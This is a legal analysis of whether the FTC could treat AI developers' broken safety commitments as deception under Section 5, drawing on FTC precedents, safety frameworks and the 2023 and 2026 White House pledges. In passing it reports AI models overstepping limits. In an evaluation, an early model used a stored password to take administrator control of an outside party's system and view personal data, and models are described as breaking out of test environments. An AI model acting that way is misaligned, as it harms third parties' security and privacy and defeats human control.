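# Could the FTC treat an AI developer's broken safety promises as consumer deception?

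## What Section 5 forbids and what AI developers promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers and polices competition. Congress created it in 1914 to fight monopolies. In 1938, according to the FTC's own short history, Congress added a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. That ban is in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Its wording is general enough that the FTC has used it against makers of toning shoes, bogus cancer charities and, recently, sellers of AI software.

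Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), publish a great deal about the safety tests they run and the safeguards they keep. Any such statement is a safety claim, and one that promises future conduct, such as testing a model before release, is a safety commitment. If a developer breaks a safety commitment, Section 5 is an obvious federal law to try, because it covers what a company tells its customers on any subject. The FTC does not appear to have used it this way yet.

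### The three elements of deception

Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful but does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee over the dissent of two commissioners. The Commission later appended the letter to its decision in Cliffdale Associates (1984), and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992, according to Fair (2019) in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*, an outline of the law by FTC staff.

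Deception has three elements. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer. The Commission judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct about a product.

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot subscription and states on its sales page that outside experts test every model before release. It then releases a model that no outside expert has tested. The statement is express and, for that model, false, so it is likely to mislead. A reasonable subscriber would believe it. The statement is material if some subscribers, had they known the truth, would probably have chosen a rival or kept the chatbot away from their children.

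Because a claim only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to find a customer whom it actually fooled. Fair adds that the Commission need not prove actual injury either. But the claim must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, which narrows what counts as deception. The FTC's 1983 statement, using an example from an old case, explains that selling a pastry as Danish is not deceptive just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company aims its claims at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand them.

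None of the three elements concerns the company's state of mind, so the FTC need not prove an intent to deceive. In the example above, the claim would be false and would mislead subscribers even if the marketing staff believed that the outside tests took place. Evidence of intent still helps the FTC. Under the 1983 statement, the Commission presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the company meant to convey it, and that a false claim is material if the company knew, or should have known, that it was false.

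Section 5 is harder to apply to promises than to statements of fact. A developer can make a safety commitment in good faith and abandon it months later. In an ordinary fraud suit, that would usually be a defence, since the promise was honest when the company made it. But the 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services and failure to meet warranty obligations as deceptive practices, without mentioning bad faith at the outset. However, a promised service is something the seller owes the buyer, such as a repair, and it is not obvious that a chatbot subscriber is also buying the developer's tests for bioweapons risk. The FTC would probably argue instead that the commitment implied that the company had a testing programme and was following it when it made the commitment.

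### Unfairness

Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, even when the company has made no statement. In 1994 Congress added a test for unfairness to the Act, derived from the FTC's 1980 *Commission Statement of Policy on the Scope of the Consumer Unfairness Jurisdiction*. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Unfairness fits better than deception when a company has kept quiet about a danger, or when the person it harmed never saw its promises. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed an incident of roughly this sort. During an evaluation, an early version of a model found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside party's computer system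 and viewed one person's personal data. The system's owner may never have read Anthropic's safety claims. Unfairness would not be easy to prove on those facts either, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and one person's data may not be enough.

The present Commission has also been wary of using unfairness against AI products. In December 2025 it set aside its own earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The original complaint had called the review-writing service unfair and accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive, according to DiResta's law-firm review, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026). The Commission now decided that neither charge amounted to a violation of Section 5. It objected to holding a company liable for what customers might do with its tool, which is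 different from holding a developer liable for what its own model does during its own tests. Even so, this Commission is more willing to bring deception cases. DiResta finds that it has kept bringing cases over false claims about AI products while pulling back from cases about the products themselves.

### Where developers make safety claims

Developers make their fullest commitments in safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and revised since, Anthropic committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to strengthen its safeguards as those capabilities grew. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework.

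A system card is a report that a developer publishes alongside a particular model, describing the tests it ran and their results. Most of a system card describes what has already happened. For example, OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 reported that more than 50 outside experts had probed the model for risks. An investigator can check a claim like that against contracts and emails, which is rarely possible with a promise to be careful.

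Companies address buyers directly through product pages and other marketing. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial advisers in September 2026 and, as Almazora reported, has emphasised that investment recommendations and client communications remain subject to human review and approval. Terms of use tend to be more cautious. OpenAI, for example, has warned users in its terms not to treat the chatbot's output as a sole source of truth. A company charged with deception will naturally cite such warnings, but they carry limited weight under the 1983 statement. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, nor accurate body text a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline.

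Executives make safety claims in interviews, speeches and testimony, often in very general terms. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, mentions that AI executives and members of the administration share the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. Developers also make pledges to governments. Technology leaders signed the latest, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, described it as a self-regulatory accord.

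Safety claims now appear in securities filings too. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence that the models involved in its testing incidents had tried to evade human oversight. Such filings are meant for investors, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission protects, but the FTC could still compare what a company told investors with what it told customers.

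Subscribers see the product page, but the readers of a safety framework are mostly researchers, officials, journalists and competitors. This matters because a deception case requires a statement likely to mislead consumers.

### Whom the FTC can reach

Section 5 gives the FTC power over "persons, partnerships, or corporations". The U.S. Code lists exceptions, including banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers (businesses, such as telephone companies, that must serve anyone who asks). None of these exceptions describes an AI developer. Because the power extends to persons, the FTC can also bring cases against individuals. It charged the owners along with the companies in two recent cases over AI-themed business opportunities, against FBA Machine and Air AI.

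The FTC Act covers some nonprofits but not others. Its definition of a corporation, which the FTC (2025) quotes in an overview of its powers, includes a company or association that exists to carry on business "for its own profit or that of its members". That excludes genuine charities, but an organisation isn't exempt just because it calls itself a nonprofit. In 2006 the FTC won a $13 million judgment against AmeriDebt, which had passed itself off as a nonprofit credit counsellor while, according to the FTC, funnelling money to affiliated businesses. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC had jurisdiction over a real nonprofit, a dentists' association, because it provided substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members.

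Anthropic's corporate form poses no difficulty. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation kept control when the company restructured in October 2025. But the restructuring also put the business that sells ChatGPT into a public benefit corporation, so the FTC can proceed against that business without settling the foundation's status. If a promise came from the foundation alone, the FTC would have to show that the foundation was in effect working for the business's profit, or that the business had adopted the promise as its own.

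Section 5 covers foreign developers if their conduct causes reasonably foreseeable injury inside the United States, or if material conduct takes place there. Congress added this provision in 2006 with an expiry date, which it has extended twice. The provision is now set to expire on 30 September 2027.

### The path of a case

A case begins with an investigation, usually in private. To get evidence about a possible deceptive practice, the FTC's consumer protection staff use a civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory order much like a subpoena. It can require documents, testimony and written answers. The recipient can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. Separately, Section 6(b) of the Act lets the FTC demand information for a study of an industry, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of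 breaking the law.

If the Commission then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and thinks a case would be in the public interest, it can issue a complaint. Many companies settle at this point by signing a consent order, usually without admitting liability. The Commission takes public comment on the order, normally for 30 days, before deciding whether to make it final.

A company that contests an FTC complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission, and a company that loses there has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals for review. The court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them, which gives the agency a considerable advantage. The FTC can also skip its own tribunal and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

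Either route can end in an order that binds the company. Section 5 sets no penalty for a first deception, so fines mostly apply only after such an order is in place. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The statute sets the penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, and the FTC raises that amount for inflation.

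### Where things stood in December 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the investigation that summer. Curi reported that the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Anthropic has since disclosed its demand in the stock-market filing. The FTC has not announced a complaint against either company.

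The FTC also appears not to have brought a deception case against any developer over a safety framework. The AI cases DiResta reviewed in August 2026 concerned things like the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, the income buyers could expect from AI-run online shops, and an advertising service that falsely claimed to listen to conversations through people's devices. The closest thing to a safety case came from a group of state attorneys general, who sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. They alleged that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

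## Choosing a safety statement that can be proved false

To charge a developer with deception, the FTC has to identify a specific claim and allege facts that make it false or misleading. Developers have published many claims about safety, but much of what they say is either true or too vague for any fact to contradict. The FTC's case therefore depends heavily on which statement its lawyers choose.

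### What would make the claim false

A practical way to sort safety claims is to ask which document or witness would prove each one false. Statements about the present or the past, such as the number of outside testers in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, are the easiest to check this way. Statements about a process, such as "we test every model for X before release", are almost as easy. The word "every" helps the FTC because a single untested model makes the statement false.

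A measurable performance claim can be hard to prove false even though it contains a number, because a model's score depends on test conditions such as the wording of the questions and the number of attempts. A developer can often point to some version of the test that its model passed, and the dispute then shifts to whether the developer had a reasonable basis for the figure.

Promises of future conduct are harder to use because no fact outside the company makes them false on the day the company publishes them. Many also include a condition that the company gets to interpret.

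Aspirations and puffery are the least useful. Puffery is the legal term for boasts that ordinary people don't take seriously, and the FTC wrote in its 1983 statement that it generally would not pursue them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that is too general to be false: "Safety is how trust is earned". But a slogan can become a factual claim if a company puts facts next to it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a private false-advertising suit, a federal appeals court treated "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." as puffery on its own, but as a misleading factual claim once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the slogan affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, "the safest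 AI model" is probably puffery by itself, but probably not when it appears above a chart of test results.

The table below sorts eight statements in this way. Two come from the Joint Commitment, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Most of the others come from safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Each statement has a date because developers revise these documents, and a case would depend on the version in force at the time.

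| Source | Statement | Kind | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, stock-market filing (2026) | It had found no evidence that the models in its testing incidents tried to evade human oversight | Present fact | A log or message from before the filing in which staff recorded such evidence |
| Google DeepMind, framework (September 2025) | It reviews a model's safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a critical capability level | Process | The launch of such a model without a review |
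| Anthropic, on Claude for financial advisers (September 2026) | Investment recommendations and client communications remain subject to human review and approval | Process | A recommendation that reached a client before anyone approved it |
| xAI, framework (August 2025) | To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Measurable performance | xAI's own test results showing a higher rate at release |
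| OpenAI, framework (April 2025) | Models with "High" capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release | Future conduct | The release of a model rated High before OpenAI had assessed its safeguards |
| Meta, framework (February 2025) | It will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk | Future conduct, with a condition | A finding by Meta that a model had met the condition, followed by more training |
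| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Companies are to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Future conduct | No such partner after a reasonable time, or one that is not independent |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Each company is responsible for developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" | Aspiration | Probably nothing |

"Critical capability level" is Google's term for the point at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the precautions are good enough. An FTC investigator could prove Google's statement false by finding that it had launched a model above this level and that nobody had reviewed the safety case. The investigator would not need to judge whether the safety case was right.

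The same approach would help with OpenAI's commitment. Whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk is a matter of judgment, which OpenAI could defend with expert witnesses. Whether it assessed the safeguards before the release date is a much simpler question. Meta's promise has a different weakness. Meta decides when a model has reached the threshold, so it could keep the promise indefinitely by never deciding that one has. The FTC would then have to rely on an implied claim that Meta makes these assessments and makes them honestly.

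The FTC does not normally need to prove what a company knew, but Anthropic's statement about its incidents is a claim about what the company knew. One email showing that someone at Anthropic had found evidence of a model trying to evade oversight could prove the statement false. It would not be false if a model had tried to evade oversight but no one at Anthropic had found evidence of it.

If the FTC took action over broken safety promises, the developers with the most precise commitments would be the easiest to sue. Lawyers would presumably advise their clients to make vague promises instead, such as to take safety seriously. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, limits this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they still have a lot of freedom over how exacting the framework is.

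### Broken promises in privacy cases

The FTC developed its approach to broken promises largely through cases about privacy policies. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' personal information with third parties. When the business failed in 2000, it offered its customer lists for sale, and the FTC sued. The agency argued that Toysmart had misrepresented its practices by making that promise and then offering the lists for sale. Its case did not rest on Toysmart having secretly planned the sale from the start.

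Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, ran an email service that reminded patients to take their medicine. In 2001 an employee sent a message that accidentally showed all 669 subscribers one another's addresses. The FTC still charged Lilly with deception, arguing that its promise of confidentiality implied that it had suitable measures in place to protect the information. The complaint alleged that Lilly lacked such measures because it had failed to train and supervise the employee properly. The FTC in effect treated a promise about future conduct as a claim about the safeguards Lilly already had.

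The privacy cases are most useful to somebody bringing a case over AI safety because they support reading a commitment to test models as a claim that a testing programme already exists. If investigators found that the testing team had no staff when the developer made the commitment, the FTC could argue that this claim was false at the time, without having to argue about whether a promise can be false.

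The FTC has already told AI companies that it will apply its privacy precedents to them. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* describes the agency's January 2024 blog post to companies that sell access to their models. The post cited the FTC's cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp, two health services that had allegedly disclosed people's data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential. It added that AI companies must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", and gave promotional materials and terms of service as examples. The post was about data, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the promise is about.

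A deception claim depends on the promise being made to customers. A privacy policy covers information that customers hand over, often because of the policy, while a safety framework mostly covers risks to the public. Whether the framework matters to someone paying for a chatbot is a separate and difficult question. Broken privacy promises are also usually easier to identify. Whether Toysmart had offered its customer lists for sale was easy to establish, but a developer that tests a model for three days instead of three weeks may have broken its promise or may have become faster at testing.

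Technical complexity alone wouldn't protect a developer. In 2020 the FTC charged the video-call company Zoom with falsely claiming to offer end-to-end encryption, when Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. Very few of those customers could have checked the claim, which is arguably a reason for the FTC to check it for them. But Zoom settled, as did Eli Lilly and most other companies in the FTC's privacy cases, so judges have had few chances to decide when a promise broken without bad faith counts as deception. A large AI developer with good lawyers might choose to contest that question in court rather than settle.

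### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them under the headings of safety, security and trust. The most concrete was to conduct internal and external red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The commitment covered misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, such as biological and cyber attacks.

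Advocacy groups and some members of Congress welcomed the commitments but asked for enforceable rules. The American law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could already enforce the commitments. Senior officials from each company had affirmed the principles at the White House, and the government then published them. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI later posted about the commitments on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks promises it made to consumers in any public forum, and the firm saw no reason to exempt promises to follow a voluntary code.

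Kelley Drye cited as precedent the many FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC had also challenged companies' claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules. The AI commitments were loosely worded, but Kelley Drye pointed out that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, not at how a contract lawyer would read it. The firm thought at least two of the commitments were specific enough to enforce immediately: the one on testing and the one to report publicly what each system could and could not do.

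The argument's central point, that a company may not lie about keeping a promise even if it made the promise voluntarily, is hard to dispute. But the Safe Harbor cases support it less than they first appear to. Many of them concerned companies that had let their certification lapse while still claiming to hold it, including twelve that settled with the FTC in January 2014. Those claims were false statements of present fact that anyone could check against a government list, and no such list exists for AI red teaming. A closer parallel is the FTC's 2011 case over Google's social network Buzz. The agency alleged that Google had breached the substance of the Safe Harbor principles by using people's data in a new way without giving them proper notice and choice.

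The testing commitment also requires less than it seems to. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* noted that the companies were already testing their models before release, and that the commitment did not detail what the testing would involve or who would do it. A developer that gave two consultants access for an afternoon could say that it had kept its word. It would be harder to say so after releasing a major model with no external testing.

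According to the document the White House published in 2023, the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulation, so an FTC lawyer could argue that the commitments still stand even though the Biden administration has ended. The promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, but that now includes every leading model. Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the commitments, but more than three years later the agency does not appear to have tried.

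### The Joint Commitment

The newer pledge, the Joint Commitment, is shorter and has more famous signatories. Donald Trump signed it in September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Elon Musk). It followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

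The text sets out four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
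2. An internal team to check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates responded that this was not the same as enforceable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with trouble, but not the FTC. The omission means little, since he was talking about catching people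 who use AI for harm.

If Kelley Drye's argument worked in 2023, it works at least as well here. Five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed the document, and the president published it. Its opening sentence mentions trust "with customers and the public", so a company would struggle to argue that it was addressing only the government. The FTC would be asking whether a company had misled people by claiming to follow the accord, not enforcing the accord itself. The lack of a penalty clause is therefore irrelevant, since Section 5 supplies its own remedies.

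"Morally binding" could still help a developer, because the overall impression can also count in its favour. A reasonable consumer who followed the news that day would have heard the president praise the industry's "self-policing", as CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported, and Zuckerberg call the accord "a start". That consumer might well have concluded that the companies had agreed on some goals. The wording is ambiguous too. In Mascellino's account, the accord first sets out what frontier companies *should* do, which a defence lawyer would emphasise. The FTC would emphasise that the signatories then commit to the measures whether or not they become law.

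If the accord is a promise, the outside auditor and the board committee are the commitments most worth checking, because contracts and minutes would show whether a company has them. The main gap is that the text quoted by Free Press Journal sets no date for either step. A signatory with no auditor in December 2026 could reply that it was still looking for one. That reply would become less convincing with time, and it would fail if the company had meanwhile told customers that it was complying with the accord. The FTC could challenge that claim much more easily than the accord itself, because the claim would be a statement of present fact.

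The promise of internal controls would be harder to prove false, even though it has the most striking wording. The signatories promised controls meant to ensure that their models would not hack anything, so a new incident would show that the controls had failed, but not necessarily that the company had none. The FTC could try the approach it took in Eli Lilly and argue that "robust" controls implied reasonable ones. It would then need evidence about the controls themselves, which outsiders rarely have. According to CP24, the companies were also already doing some of what they promised, or had previously committed to it. If so, parts of the accord will be easy to keep.

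### Escape clauses

Several developers state in their frameworks that they may not follow them exactly. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google described the first version of its framework as exploratory and said it expected the document to change. Clauses like these make a deception case harder, because someone who has read the whole document can't reasonably believe the promise is absolute.

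How much a qualification protects a company depends on where the company makes the claim. A qualification on page 12 of a framework offers little protection if the company makes the same claim without it on a sales page. According to MediaPost, the FTC warned AI companies in its January 2024 post against putting key disclosures behind hyperlinks or in legalese.

An escape clause can also contain promises. OpenAI wrote that it would confirm that the risks had really changed before relaxing its requirements, and that it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If it relaxed them without saying so publicly, the clause would be part of the case against it. It is far easier to check whether a company publicly acknowledged a change than whether a safeguard was sufficient.

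### Rewriting the promise first

A developer that expects to break a commitment could change it instead. The leading FTC case on this is Gateway Learning (2004). Gateway sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, and its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting this information, including the age ranges and sexes of customers' children, to marketers. A few months later it rewrote the policy to allow this, and kept renting information it had collected under the old policy.

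The FTC treated each stage separately. It alleged that Gateway deceived customers by renting out their information while the old promise was still on its website, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice. It added another deception charge because Gateway had promised to notify customers of changes and allegedly had not. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals.

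FTC staff applied Gateway Learning to AI in a February 2024 post warning companies against quietly changing their terms of service. A company that adopts looser data practices, such as training AI on its customers' data, may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it tells customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment. A company can still change its practices for the future if it says so clearly, and neither the case nor the post suggests that it must keep the same policy forever.

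This leaves a developer considerable freedom to change its safety framework. The retroactive change harmed Gateway's customers because they had already handed over information that they could not take back. A chatbot subscriber who dislikes a new safety framework can cancel, so the FTC would find it difficult to show an injury that subscribers could not reasonably avoid, except perhaps for those who had paid a year in advance or businesses that had built products on a particular model.

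Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 shows how close a company can come to breaking a safety promise. The policy required a set of safeguards, known as the ASL-3 standard, for models that might significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These included security against theft of the model. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, meaning roughly employees with continuing access to the systems that handle the model. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard a week before it had to meet it.

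It would be hard to call this deception, because Anthropic had published the new version and noted the change before the release, and its announcement was accurate under the new definition. The FTC's best argument would be that Anthropic kept the name "ASL-3" for a standard that now required less, so someone who had read the earlier policy could have taken the announcement to mean that the model was secure against insiders. But that reader would more likely be an AI policy researcher than an ordinary subscriber.

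A larger revision followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready, regardless of what competitors were doing. It announced the change openly and explained why. People who had chosen Claude because of the old pledge might feel let down, but Section 5 does not forbid a company to change its policy after fair warning. The FTC would have a case only if Anthropic had kept advertising the old pledge, or had stopped following it before announcing the change.

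An investigator would therefore want three dates: when the company decided to stop following a commitment, when it acted on the decision, and when it told the public. If it acted before it told the public, the published commitment was false in the meantime, as Gateway's privacy policy was. Developers have made this easier to check by promising to announce their changes. Anthropic, for example, promised to update the public version of its policy before any change took effect. California's law is more lenient, since it gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and explain it. A developer could therefore comply with California law while its website displayed the old promise for up to 30 days, but that compliance would probably not be a defence under Section 5.

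## Showing that the statement mattered to consumers

Even if a developer broke a very specific promise, the FTC has to show that the promise was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was material to what people bought or how they used it. This is probably the hardest part of a deception case over promises in safety frameworks, because very few customers have read these frameworks.

### What a reasonable consumer would understand

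The meaning of a claim depends partly on its audience. The FTC wrote in its 1983 statement that it would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure. A system card is closer to the advertisement aimed at doctors, since most of its readers know that a good score on one test does not make a model safe. A sentence on the page where people download ChatGPT has a much wider audience. If a claim were aimed at parents, the FTC would read it as a parent would.

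A claim can have more than one reasonable meaning, and the company is liable if any of them is false. Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model for catastrophic risks. An AI researcher would think of tests for whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, for example. A parent might conclude that the chatbot is safe for a teenager to use alone. If the parent's reading is reasonable, the developer has made that claim too, whether or not it meant to.

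The second claim is implied. The FTC can find an implied claim by looking at the advertisement as a whole, but only if the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), which cites *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). Otherwise the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what it told them. An express claim needs no such evidence because its words establish its meaning.

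### When business customers count as consumers

Section 5 doesn't define "consumer", and the FTC has long used it to protect businesses as well as individuals. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a case in which most of the alleged victims were small businesses and nonprofits that had leased telecoms equipment. In 2022 a court in Georgia held FleetCor liable for deceiving the businesses that bought its fuel cards. A large bank would probably count as a consumer too, although the FTC has less reason to spend its budget on customers who can afford to sue.

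Free users count as consumers too. Nomi Technologies sold shops a service that tracked visitors through their phones. In 2015, the FTC charged Nomi over a promise it had made to shoppers, who paid it nothing.

Business customers help the FTC show that a safety promise mattered, because some of them read safety documents before they buy. But the FTC would judge a claim aimed at these customers in light of what they know. A bank's compliance team that reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework will also read its escape clause, so the bank would struggle to show that the promise had misled it.

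### What the FTC can presume

The Commission doesn't always need evidence that a claim was material, because under the 1983 statement it presumes that express claims are. The reasoning is that a business would not promote something unless it thought customers were interested. This reasoning fits a sales page better than a safety framework, which a company may publish because governments want one. Many developers published theirs after promising to do so at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

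The Commission also treats claims as material if they "significantly involve health, safety, or other areas" that would concern a reasonable consumer. A claim that a chatbot will not encourage self-harm fits easily, because the usual concern in consumer law is that a product will hurt its user or people nearby. A claim about bioweapons testing fits less easily. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, its subscribers are in no more danger than anybody else, and cancelling a subscription would not protect them. The FTC could still argue that reasonable people are concerned about mass-casualty risks, which is surely true, but a court might want evidence that this concern affects which chatbot they use.

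A company can rebut these presumptions, and some implied claims aren't presumed material at all. Sayyed points to an endnote in the 1983 statement where the Commission promised to take "special caution" over materiality in such cases. An implied claim is presumed material if the company intended to make it, so a marketing memo proposing to "make parents feel safe" could help the FTC more than a survey would.

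Without a presumption, the 1983 statement suggests three kinds of evidence: a higher price than a comparable product without the feature, a reliable consumer survey, or credible testimony. The FTC had strong evidence in *Kraft*, where the company had exaggerated the calcium in its cheese slices. In a survey, 71% of respondents rated calcium as very or extremely important in their decision to buy the slices, and Kraft's internal documents showed that the company thought the calcium message helped sales. A price comparison would be less helpful against an AI developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both long charged about $20 a month for their standard subscriptions, so neither obviously charges extra for safety.

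The FTC is more cautious about suing over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because their sellers need repeat customers. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit this description. They may fit it for accuracy or writing style, which a subscriber can judge within a week, but no one can tell from using ChatGPT whether OpenAI ran its bioweapons tests.

### Few buyers read a safety framework

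The framework's readers are mostly officials, investors and researchers. A defence lawyer would first argue that the framework could not have affected what subscribers bought if almost none of them have opened it.

The FTC's best answer comes from the Nomi case. Nomi's privacy policy promised that people could opt out of tracking on its website and at any shop using its technology. The website opt-out worked, but no shop offered one. Wright (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, argued that the broken promise about shops was immaterial. During the relevant period, 3,840 people visited Nomi's website and 146 (3.8%) opted out there. That was a high rate for an online opt-out, and Wright inferred that the people who cared about tracking had opted out at their first chance.

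The majority replied in *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2015), quoting the Commission's 1999 decision against Novartis over advertisements for back-pain pills. That decision held that materiality "is not a test of the effectiveness of the communication in reaching large numbers". Materiality concerns the likely effect on a consumer whom the claim did reach. People who read a privacy policy tend to care about privacy, so the promise probably mattered to them. Some of the 96.2% who had not opted out online might have been planning to do so in a shop.

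If courts accepted this rule, a case about a safety framework could succeed even if few subscribers had read it, since those who did presumably care about safety more than most. But Nomi settled, so no court reviewed the majority's reasoning. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) complained that the FTC was making law through such settlements and had nearly abandoned the materiality requirement. Nomi's promise also offered readers a step they could take with their own phones. A safety framework offers subscribers no comparable step, except perhaps choosing a different company.

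People sometimes choose products for the sake of others, and the FTC has protected consumers who do. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel" cars that were built to cheat on emissions tests. The extra pollution affected everyone, not drivers in particular, yet the settlement made up to $10 billion available to owners. A subscriber who pays for Claude because Anthropic seems more careful about dangerous models is in a similar position to a driver who wanted a cleaner car, except that Volkswagen made its claim in television commercials.

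The FTC's job would therefore be much easier if the developer had repeated the promise where customers would see it. Archived sales pages, app-store descriptions and emails to subscribers would prove that. The best evidence might be the developer's own experiments with different versions of a sales page. If the version that mentioned outside testing led to more subscriptions, that result would be direct evidence that the promise was material.

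For business customers, the evidence is in the purchasing records. Large companies often send suppliers questionnaires about security and risk, and the developer's sales team might answer by attaching or quoting its safety framework. A contract that refers to the framework would be even stronger evidence. The FTC could also ask a purchasing manager whether the company would have bought the product without those assurances.

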